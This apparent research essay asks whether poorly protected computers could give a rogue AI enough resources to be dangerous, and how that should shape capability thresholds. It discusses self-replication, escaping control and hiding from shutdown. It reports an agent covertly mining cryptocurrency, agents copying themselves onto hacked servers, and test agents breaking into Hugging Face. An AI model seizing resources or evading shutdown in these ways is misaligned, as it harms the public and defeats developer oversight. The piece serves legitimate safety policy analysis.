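# Do weakly defended targets hold enough to make a rogue AI dangerous? Target difficulty, target value and capability thresholds

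## What a rogue AI would need and where it could get it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operators and obtains resources for itself. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) uses the term in much the same way, for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. A model might copy itself out of the company that built it, or a person might start an agent (a model connected to tools that let it browse the web, write code and run programs) and then lose the ability to stop it. The definition excludes a model that a criminal uses to steal money but can still switch off.

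Developers and governments test models for the skills that a rogue AI would need. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which they judge a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use it. To set one, they have to decide which computers, accounts or institutions a dangerous model would have to be able to take over. If any computer counts, the threshold is very low, because some machines on the internet have hardly any protection. If the model would have to take over places that hold large amounts of money and computing power, the threshold is higher, perhaps much higher. Developers and governments risk burdening harmless models with costly safeguards if they set the threshold too low, and missing a dangerous model if they set it too high.

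### Where the idea came from

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), researchers at ARC Evals, which later became METR, put the worry about self-sustaining AI into a testable form. They gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to an AI's combined abilities to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles outside the laboratory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the idea into earning money, acquiring computing power, installing copies on new machines and adapting when circumstances change.

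These abilities belong together because they reinforce one another. If one copy of a model earns more in a month than its hardware costs to rent, the surplus goes towards a second copy, the two together pay for more, and the number grows without human help. If a copy earns less than its hardware costs, all the copies stop running once the starting money is gone, unless they can steal hardware.

The ARC Evals team built simple agents from the language models of the day and gave them 12 tasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them "far from capable" of the full set of abilities. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, later proposed the same set of abilities as a danger threshold. It asked readers whether the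 tasks were at the right level of difficulty, "neither too early nor too late".

In the experiments behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. Past safety frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic listed autonomous replication as an ability that calls for safeguards. The right level of target difficulty is still an open question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Such a system would lack skill at the harmful task itself and might also lack resources.

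### The resources at issue

A rogue AI would first need computing power, because a model can produce text or take actions only while processors are running it. With more processors, it could run more copies of itself or get more work from each copy. Computing power is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

A rogue AI with money could rent computing power by the hour and pay for internet addresses, online accounts and people to do what software cannot. *SOCK* (2025), a set of tests for self-replication, omits financial access because it is hard to simulate, but acknowledges that many of the riskier ways for an agent to persist depend on acquiring computing power, and therefore on money to buy it. A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, whereas a bank has to check who its customer is. Marino and Juels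 treat the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources.

Access to other systems means passwords, digital keys, logged-in accounts and network connections. It is mostly useful for getting other things. For example, a thief who steals the key to a company's cloud account can use the computing power the company rents. Some harms also require access directly. An attacker who wants to cause a power cut has to reach the machines that control the grid.

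A rogue AI also needs places to run where people won't find it or can't shut it down. These might include a server whose owner never reads the activity logs, a hosting firm that doesn't check what its customers run, or a country whose authorities cannot or will not act. Spreading to more machines also helps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once agents replicate beyond the machines they started on, there is no single way to shut them all down.

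A rogue AI could convert these resources into one another, usually at a loss. It could use money to rent processors, or use processors to earn money through paid work or through mining, in which a cryptocurrency network rewards computers for performing calculations. Marino and Juels describe a small real case in which researchers at Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to.

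### Why a copy needs graphics memory

In practice, a copy of a large language model needs a machine with enough graphics memory, the fast memory attached to a graphics processor, or GPU. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to fetch billions of these numbers and combine them with the text so far. Ordinary memory and disks deliver them too slowly for much useful work.

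The memory needed to run a model equals the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up, plus working memory, which grows with the length of the text the model is handling. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can also compress it to 4 bits, or half a byte, but Google cautions in the documentation for its Gemma models that this makes a model somewhat less capable.

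Gemma 3 27B is a small example. It is an open-weight model, so its parameters are public and anyone can run a copy. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements* gives a total of 70.3 gigabytes when the model handles about 4,000 tokens of text. That fits on one 80-gigabyte H100. At 4 bits the total drops to 17.6 gigabytes, and Yvinec and Culliton (2025) report in *Gemma 3 QAT Models* that the compressed model runs on an RTX 3090, a 24-gigabyte graphics card for home computers.

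The compressed model fits on the card only while the text it is processing is short. It needs 27.4 gigabytes with 32,000 tokens, which is more than the card has, and 61 with 128,000. An agent that works on a break-in for days builds up long records, so it would have to keep discarding or summarising them to stay on such a card. The Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B* estimates that the 4-bit version of the newer Gemma 4 31B needs 17 to 20 gigabytes, and 37 to 40 with text of the maximum length, which would also exceed the card's memory.

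Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, needs far more hardware than Gemma 3 27B. It came close to the leading American models of the time, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as Gemma 3 27B. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token, because it divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and selects 16 of the 896 each time. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the storage needed, since the next token may need different experts. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* points out that the operator therefore has to keep all of them available.

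Further compression would save little memory, since NVIDIA describes the weights as already using a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires at least eighteen H100s, not counting working memory, which in practice means three of the eight-chip servers common in data centres. Doing it with gaming cards would mean linking about sixty of them. Kimi K3 is also no longer the largest open model. By November 2026 Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the biggest in the world.

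An AI that breaks into an ordinary office laptop can therefore use it to store files or relay messages, but not to run Kimi K3. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* mentions two ways around the memory requirement, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and more efficient software for running models. *The Closing Window* estimates that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster of machines that no authority monitors. An agent can also send its requests to a model that a company hosts instead of running a local copy. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum discussion, treats such agents as a separate threat because they don't need to be able to steal or run a model. However, they depend on the hosting company, which can close the account if it notices them.

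### Targets, hardness and value

A target is anything a rogue AI might take resources from, such as a computer, a cryptocurrency exchange, a wallet or a state institution. Its hardness is how much skill it takes to break into it. Anyone with the right password or key can control a computer, and sometimes so can anyone who finds a flaw in its software. A home security camera that still has its factory password is a soft target, or one with low hardness, because anybody can look the password up. A bank's payment system is hard if specialists watch it and every large transfer has to pass several independent checks.

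The value of a target is the usable money or computing power that a rogue AI would gain from it. Hospital records, for example, count only for what a thief could get for them, however much they matter to the hospital and its patients. Cashing out means turning access into money or computing power that the thief can use. It can fail, as when someone steals a large sum but finds no one willing to exchange it. Reachable value is what a target gives access to beyond what it holds itself. A receptionist's computer that holds almost nothing may still give access to a network that holds a great deal.

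### The argument and the replies

In these terms, the argument against thresholds based on the weakest targets has three steps:

1. A rogue AI needs substantial resources before it can do large-scale harm.
2. Soft targets hold few resources.
3. So a model that can take over only soft targets is not yet dangerous.

The total resources a rogue AI needs before it can do a particular harm, its resource requirement, depend on the harm. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and harm on that scale would presumably take far more resources than emptying a few bank accounts would. A smaller requirement weakens the argument that poorly defended targets hold too little to make a rogue AI dangerous. If a handful of gaming graphics cards were enough, badly protected home computers could supply them.

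The second step is the factual claim that more valuable targets tend to be harder to attack. One reason to expect this is that owners with more to lose can justify spending more on protection. Only evidence about particular kinds of target can show whether the pattern holds and how large the exceptions are.

This conclusion affects where to set a capability threshold. A weakest-target threshold is the skill needed to compromise the easiest target, regardless of what that target holds, while a resource-based threshold is the lowest skill at which the reachable targets together meet the resource requirement. A model that can only try factory passwords passes the weakest-target threshold. It could take over many cameras and home routers, but none of them could run a copy of it. If the first two steps of the argument are right, a weakest-target threshold overstates the danger from this model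 and triggers safeguards too early.

There are three main replies. Some weakly defended targets are valuable. Others hold little but give access to valuable ones. Many small gains can also add up, especially through scalable attacks, where the resources needed grow much more slowly than the number of targets.

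## How a threshold depends on the targets it assumes

How far apart a weakest-target threshold and a resource-based one lie depends on how hard each target is, how much it holds and how much the rogue AI needs. A simple rule ties these together. Give every target a hardness on some scale and a value in H100-equivalents, and let c stand for a model's skill, measured on the same scale as hardness. The resources within the model's reach are then:

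R(c) = (total usable value of all targets with hardness c or less) − (the costs of taking and holding them)

The resource-based threshold is the smallest c at which R(c) meets the resource requirement. The weakest-target threshold is the lowest hardness of any target.

The AI's losses include the computing power it uses during break-ins, the effort of replacing machines whose owners detect and remove it, and whatever it loses in cashing out. An AI that plans sensibly will skip any target that would use up more resources than it yields, so R(c) never falls as skill rises. The resource-based threshold therefore can't be lower than the weakest-target threshold, and the two are equal only if the weakest targets hold enough resources by themselves.

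The rule is crude because it treats skill as a single number, although a model may be good at finding flaws in websites and bad at deceiving a bank clerk. It also assumes that a model with enough skill always succeeds. It is still useful for seeing which facts change the threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose the world contains three kinds of target, taking them uses no resources, and a rogue AI needs 5,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

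| Target | Number | Hardness | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total | R(c) at this hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home machines | 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Company servers | 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Data centres | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 |

A model with a skill of 1 can take every home machine and still have only a fifth of what it needs. A skill of 2 adds nothing, because no target has a hardness of 2. At a skill of 3, the model can also take the company servers, which raises its total to 9,000, and that is enough. The resource-based threshold is therefore 3, while the weakest-target threshold is 1. A developer who used the lower threshold would put safeguards on models that could seize 100,000 computers and still have far less than they need.

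Now suppose that the staff of one data centre forget to put a password on a control panel, so that its hardness drops from 5 to 1. A model with a skill of 1 then gets 11,000 H100-equivalents, and the resource-based threshold falls to 1, although the other 101,009 targets have not changed. A single exception can therefore determine the threshold if it is large enough, even when value and hardness go together almost perfectly across the world.

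The threshold depends just as much on how much compute the AI needs. If the data centre is closed again but the AI needs only 500 H100-equivalents, the threshold is again 1, because the home machines together hold 1,000.

That result depends on the AI being able to use a hundredth of an H100 at a time. If each copy needs a whole H100 on one machine, the home machines are useless to it, however many there are, and the threshold returns to 3. A very large model such as Kimi K3, which needs at least eighteen H100s, wouldn't fit on one of the eight-H100 company servers. Unless the AI could find several servers close enough together to link, it would need a data centre, and the threshold would rise to 5.

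The difficulty of keeping control of machines has a more gradual effect. If the AI needs 500 H100-equivalents and there is no memory limit, it has to hold at least half of the home machines at once. If their owners keep resetting them and it never holds more than 40,000, it has only 400 H100-equivalents and also needs the company servers.

The example also shows that asking how hard the typical target is can be misleading, because the same targets seem poorly defended when counted by number and well defended when weighted by computing power. Home machines make up 99 percent of the targets, so the average hardness by number is only 1.02. Weighting by computing power raises the average to 4.8, because data centres hold about 92 percent of it.

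The AI needs 5,000 of the 109,000 H100-equivalents in the example, or a little under 5 percent, and it will start with the easiest to get. The threshold therefore depends on how hard it is to get the easiest 5 percent of the computing power, not on either average. Evidence that most of the world's chips are in well-protected buildings supports a high threshold less than it seems to, unless the AI needs a large share of them.

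### How much a rogue AI would need

People who debate autonomous replication disagree enormously about how much hardware it requires. The smallest requirement anyone defends is enough to run one copy that nobody can find and switch off. That means three eight-chip servers for Kimi K3, or eight servers (64 H100s) for a model with 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, which leaves a little room for working memory. Some companies rent out such servers with few or no identity checks, so a rogue AI with money might not need to break into anything.

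Even so small a requirement may be worth taking seriously, because an AI of this size could be very hard to get rid of. It could split into dozens or hundreds of groups, each with its own hosting and accounts, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. It could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops or to set up companies that order hardware on its behalf. Police and armies have struggled for years to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups that work in a similar way. None of this takes superhuman ability, and a decent software engineer could probably do most of it.

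But a rogue AI would need much more to cause large-scale harm than to survive. Many people who expect rogue AIs to survive agree, and don't expect them to acquire even 5 percent of the world's AI chips, or to do great damage without further abilities or many more resources.

Sceptics go further and argue that a rogue AI would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models. Otherwise, it would soon face defenders with much better AI. It would have to make that progress with a tiny fraction of the laboratories' computing power, while hiding. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to find. Even if the authorities couldn't prevent its crimes, they might stop it from spending the proceeds on chips. On this view, a rogue AI would need close to the computing power of a leading laboratory, and weakly defended targets are nearly irrelevant.

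Much of the disagreement depends on whether the laboratories slow down. If companies or governments paused AI development because they had found it too dangerous, a rogue AI would no longer have to match their old pace, and a modest amount of stolen computing power might be enough for it to catch up. Sceptics reply that a world organised enough to agree on a pause could also cut off most of a rogue AI's supply of chips. That is plausible, but cutting off the chips might be harder than enforcing the pause, because a scattered group of agents has no address or employees, as a laboratory does.

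A low threshold can also be justified even if a rogue AI would need much more capability to be dangerous. A model that can't even rent a server and keep itself running is very unlikely to manage anything worse on its own, so testing for replication is an easy way to rule out most of the danger from rogue agents. A model that passes the test may still be harmless, however, and the test doesn't cover an AI that does damage from inside the company that built it, using access its developers gave it.

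The requirement also depends on how harm is defined, and OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

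It is reasonable to assume that an AI needs tens or hundreds of H100-equivalents if it only has to survive, and many thousands if it has to compete. The three-step argument is strong against an AI that has to compete but weak against one that only has to survive, since a handful of badly protected servers might meet that AI's needs.

### What the developers' frameworks say

Leading developers have moved away from treating replication by itself as a trigger for safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* traces the change at Anthropic. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for models that could replicate. In 2024 Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those protections, and in version 3.0 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

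Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) appeared on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April, Anthropic clarified one of the remaining thresholds, which covers models that greatly speed up AI research. By July the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

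OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It divides dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories, which can hold up a release, and Research Categories, which it studies without setting firm thresholds. It moved replication from a broader category called Model Autonomy to the Research Categories, saying that the route from replication to severe harm is not yet clear enough. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a developer who prepares only for dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with autonomous systems.

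OpenAI's definition of replication also covers only an AI that survives, copies itself, gathers resources and does severe harm through crime, all without using abilities from a Tracked Category. Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, so an AI that grew by hacking would instead come under the cybersecurity thresholds, which depend on how well protected its targets are.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model,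 and also during development for a Critical one.

Breaking into unprotected machines is not enough for a model to reach High by the first route. In the worked example, High would be around 3 and Critical around 5. The match is loose because the second route to High has no condition on how hard the target is, so a model could qualify by finding flaws in poorly protected software on a large scale. OpenAI also wrote these thresholds mainly with criminals and hostile states in mind, who already have money and computers and so don't face the resource requirement that a rogue AI does.

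The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the wording about hardened targets and adds three tiers for loss of control. One example in the top tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures", which assumes that somebody is trying to stop it. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In practice this lowers the threshold, because a model gets the safeguards before anyone has shown that it needs them.

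Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, assumed relatively weakly defended targets. One capability level covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. Another covered models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company has since rewritten both levels.

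The general direction is only modest evidence that soft targets are a poor guide to danger, because developers also have a commercial reason to prefer thresholds that their models reach later.

### How long models take to get from soft targets to hard ones

A threshold based on the weakest targets is too early only by the time models take to progress from weakly defended targets to well-defended ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built two test networks that give some idea of how long this takes.

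The easier one, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

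The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI built its hardest network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its office, administration and research systems separate, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. The designers did not deliberately add a way in. To succeed, a model had to recover the password hash of the research system's main administrator. An intruder can log in with this hash, which is a scrambled form of the password.

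On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. The models did things AISI had not seen in its earlier networks: they designed experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built their own tools.

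The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. The researchers had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were meant to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses the difference between getting into an organisation's network and starting inside it. AISI plans to test the two separately.

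Even with these reservations, the interval was short. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

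OpenAI's own ratings give a similar figure, with about seven months between High and Critical in cybersecurity. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Experts had tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it had found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

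The interval is longer if it starts with very weakly defended targets. The Last Ones is much harder than a camera with a factory password. It is also harder than the servers in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each of which had one simple flaw and no layers of defence. The oldest model that replicated in those experiments dates from May 2025, about sixteen months before Astra.

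AISI has also measured progress by how long an expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that, for cybersecurity tasks that leading models complete with 80 percent reliability, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. If a hard target takes an expert eight times as long as a soft one, models need three doublings to progress from soft targets to hard ones, which would take about 14 months at that rate. It may take less time, since Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have done better than this trend.

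These estimates run from five months to about sixteen, but they cover only the move from soft targets to fairly hard ones, and some targets are harder still. The testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. If the places that hold most of the world's AI chips are as hard to attack as the Elite challenges, or if skilled people watch them around the clock, models may not yet have reached the upper threshold.

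Many ordinary companies are probably easier to break into than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. He added that the test did not show that the models could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

Both networks provide little evidence about value. A model that recovers an administrator's password can overcome a certain level of hardness, but it still has to find something on the network worth taking and turn it into money. The $168 is still useful as a cost in the formula. If an AI got into a network of this kind as reliably as it did in the test, it would need to find very little there to make a profit at that cost.

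Open-weight models go through the same stages later. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cites an AISI estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months in cybersecurity, and expects models comparable to Astra to become openly available during 2027. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. It cautions that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, the ability to attack weakly defended networks will become public around the time the best private models learn to attack hardened ones.

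### The costs of setting a threshold too low or too high

The safeguards for Astra show how much computing power and time a developer can lose when a threshold is too low. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. The company also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back.

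Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. If safeguards stop defenders from using a model to find and fix flaws, some targets will stay weakly defended for longer.

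Because the interval between soft and hard targets is short, an early threshold requires only about a few months of extra caution for a developer's newest model. But many smaller and cheaper models will pass a weakest-target threshold and never reach a resource-based one, so their developers would have to maintain the safeguards for as long as anyone used the models. The burden is greater still for open-weight models, because users who run their own copies can remove most safeguards, and the only reliable precaution is not to publish the model.

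The harm from setting a threshold too high is harder to see in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made safeguards during development a general requirement only at the Critical level, which was too late in this case because OpenAI had not yet rated any model as Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal test in which models could use tools.

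The incident did not produce a self-sustaining rogue AI, and it caused far less harm than either of OpenAI's definitions requires. But it shows that a model can do real damage to outsiders before it reaches a threshold based on hardened targets. A threshold also has to leave time for preparation. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of its projects with the model were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. If a developer needs several months to build safeguards, and models take only five months to progress from beating soft targets to beating hard ones, the developer has to start work at about the time its models can beat the soft ones.

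A rough calculation helps compare the two kinds of error. Suppose that safeguards cost a developer $1 billion over the months between the two thresholds, and that a dangerous model released without them would do $200 billion of damage, near the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm. The early safeguards are worth having if they reduce the chance of that damage by more than half a percentage point. If the damage were only $1 billion, they could not save more than they cost.

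The calculation favours caution when the possible harm is very large, but it doesn't justify every early threshold. If the three-step argument is right, a model that can beat only soft targets has almost no chance of doing $200 billion of damage by itself, so safeguards can't reduce that chance by half a percentage point. A developer that weighs only its own losses will tend to set the threshold too high, because it bears most of the losses from an early threshold, while most of those from a late one would fall on the public.

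## Why attackers do not simply choose the weakest target

Around 2010 roughly two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. One survey found that 90 percent used the same password for more than one account and 20 percent had used a pet's name or an important date as one. Yet criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5 percent of users a year. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft collected these figures in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) and asked why so many badly protected people escape harm.

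Their answer, which Herley developed in several other papers, is that besides breaking in, an attacker has to find people worth robbing and get the money out, and for most potential victims the whole effort costs more than it brings in. The formula for R(c), the resources within a model's reach, subtracts these costs from the total value of the targets. If the costs are high, weakly defended targets provide even less than they hold, and a weakest-target threshold overstates the danger by more.

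### The profit condition

Security experts often imagine a single attacker who keeps trying until something works. Against such an attacker, a defender is only as safe as the weakest point in the defences. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that few people can have an attacker like that. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, there would be a thousand internet users for each of them. Criminals therefore have to choose, and those who want money can keep going only if

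E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attempt and C is the cost. The average has to include failed attempts, which bring in nothing. The cost has to include finding victims and cashing out as well as the break-in itself.

A thief who spends $1 attacking each of 1,000 bank accounts and takes $300 from five of them makes a profit of $500. If the people who help move the money keep half of the $1,500 stolen, the thief loses $250.

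Cashing out is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who accept a transfer from the victim's account and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts cancelling the transfers. According to Herley, the supply of mules limited this kind of theft far more than the supply of stolen passwords, which reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

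If an attempt costs nothing, any gain is a profit, so the profit condition stops mattering. Herley accepts this but argues that the cost never quite reaches zero. If attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

Spam and viruses are scalable attacks, meaning that an attacker can reach twice as many victims with hardly any more work. A targeted attack takes some work for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the work.

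Mass attacks can reach far more people than targeted attacks for the same money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign also cost that much, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labor on each victim could have reached 386 people for the same money.

A targeted attacker can't make up for reaching fewer people just by succeeding more often. In one experiment, personalised phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) fooled 72 percent of recipients, 4.5 times the 16 percent fooled by generic ones. But a spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people as a targeted attacker. Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are much richer than average, and a way to identify them. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the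 average wealth, which is concentrated enough for such victims to exist but also means that targeted attackers ignore almost everybody.

Another reason to expect valuable targets to be harder to break into is that they attract more persistent attackers. A company with a lot to steal has to keep out people who will spend weeks trying to get in, while a household mostly has to keep out automated attacks.

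### Why a mass attacker faces everyone's defences

An attacker who tries the same trick on a large number of people earns the average result, including from everyone who was careful. In a slightly simplified version of Florêncio and Herley's notation, the expected profit from attacking N people is

(1 − p) × (s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + … + s_N G_N) − C(N)

where s₁ is the chance that the first person falls for the trick, G₁ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and p is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft anyway. Each person who takes more care lowers one of the terms. If enough people do so, the total falls below the cost and the attacker gives up on the method, which also protects the people who took no care at all. Florêncio and Herley conclude that a mass attacker faces the sum of everyone's efforts, whereas an attacker who is after one particular person faces only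 that person's weakest point.

Their example is a bank customer who has $100 in an account and uses their dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1 percent of customers do this, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers do the same, they all get into the same account and must split the $100. Each attacker makes an average of $1, or a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried.

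The customer in this example is safe partly because other people have different bad habits. That protection disappears when everyone depends on the same system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve economists, considers financial firms whose AI agents all run on one underlying model. An attacker's potential gain can then grow with the number of agents while the attack takes no more effort, so a single flaw could make a scalable attack on valuable targets possible.

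Florêncio and Herley restrict their argument to attackers who want money and don't care whom they take it from, which excludes spies, vandals and anyone with a grudge. A rogue AI collecting money from strangers would fit this description. The argument would not apply if the AI needed one particular thing, such as access to a certain power station, because it would then have a reason to keep trying until it found the weak point.

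Herley writes that most assets escape because nobody targets them, not because they are impregnable. There may be many soft and valuable targets that criminals have left alone only because finding them cost too much. A long history without thefts is therefore poor evidence that such targets are well defended, and anything that lowers attackers' costs could expose many of them at once.

### Finding the targets that pay

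An attacker who could recognise good targets in advance would not have to face everyone's combined defences. Herley calculates how accurate the attacker would have to be. If 1 target in 10,000 would pay, and the attacker needs 1 success in every 20 attempts to cover costs, the chosen targets must be on average 500 times as likely to pay as targets picked at random.

A population of a million has 100 good targets and 999,900 bad ones. The attacker looks for a visible sign of a good target, such as an address or an occupation. Even if all 100 good targets show the sign, the attacker can tolerate only 19 failures for each success, or 1,900 in total, so no more than 0.19 percent of the bad targets can show it. The sign has to be about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones.

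Herley's shortcut is to divide the success rate the attacker needs by the share of targets that are good:

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

The exact answer is 526, but the shortcut is close enough when good targets are rare.

Very few signs are that informative. A mammogram is positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't, and doctors had decades of research and millions of cases to learn from. A thief has to learn from previous victims, but can't find many without already knowing what to look for. The thief could wait for near-certain cases, but would then miss most good targets.

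A wealthy target is worth attacking only if the attacker can get the money out. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is no sure way to get rich. He suggests that the scammers in the title tell an absurd story because sensible people ignore it and the few who reply are likely to pay. This saves the scammers hours of correspondence with people who wouldn't pay.

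### How AI changes the costs

The success rate an attacker needs depends on the cost of an attempt. Suppose a success brings in $20 and each attempt costs $1. The attacker then needs 1 success in 20 attempts, which requires a sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If AI reduces the cost to 1 cent, 1 success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign has to be only 5 times as common. At a fifth of a cent, the attacker breaks even with 1 success in 10,000 and can attack everybody without looking for signs. In this example, the search problem disappears once the cost falls by a factor of 500, even though it has not reached zero.

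For some kinds of work, AI has already cut costs by more than that. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that a language model can write a phishing email based on the victim's social media posts for $0.002 to $0.004. The hour of work in Herley's comparison cost about $7.25, at least 1,800 times as much.

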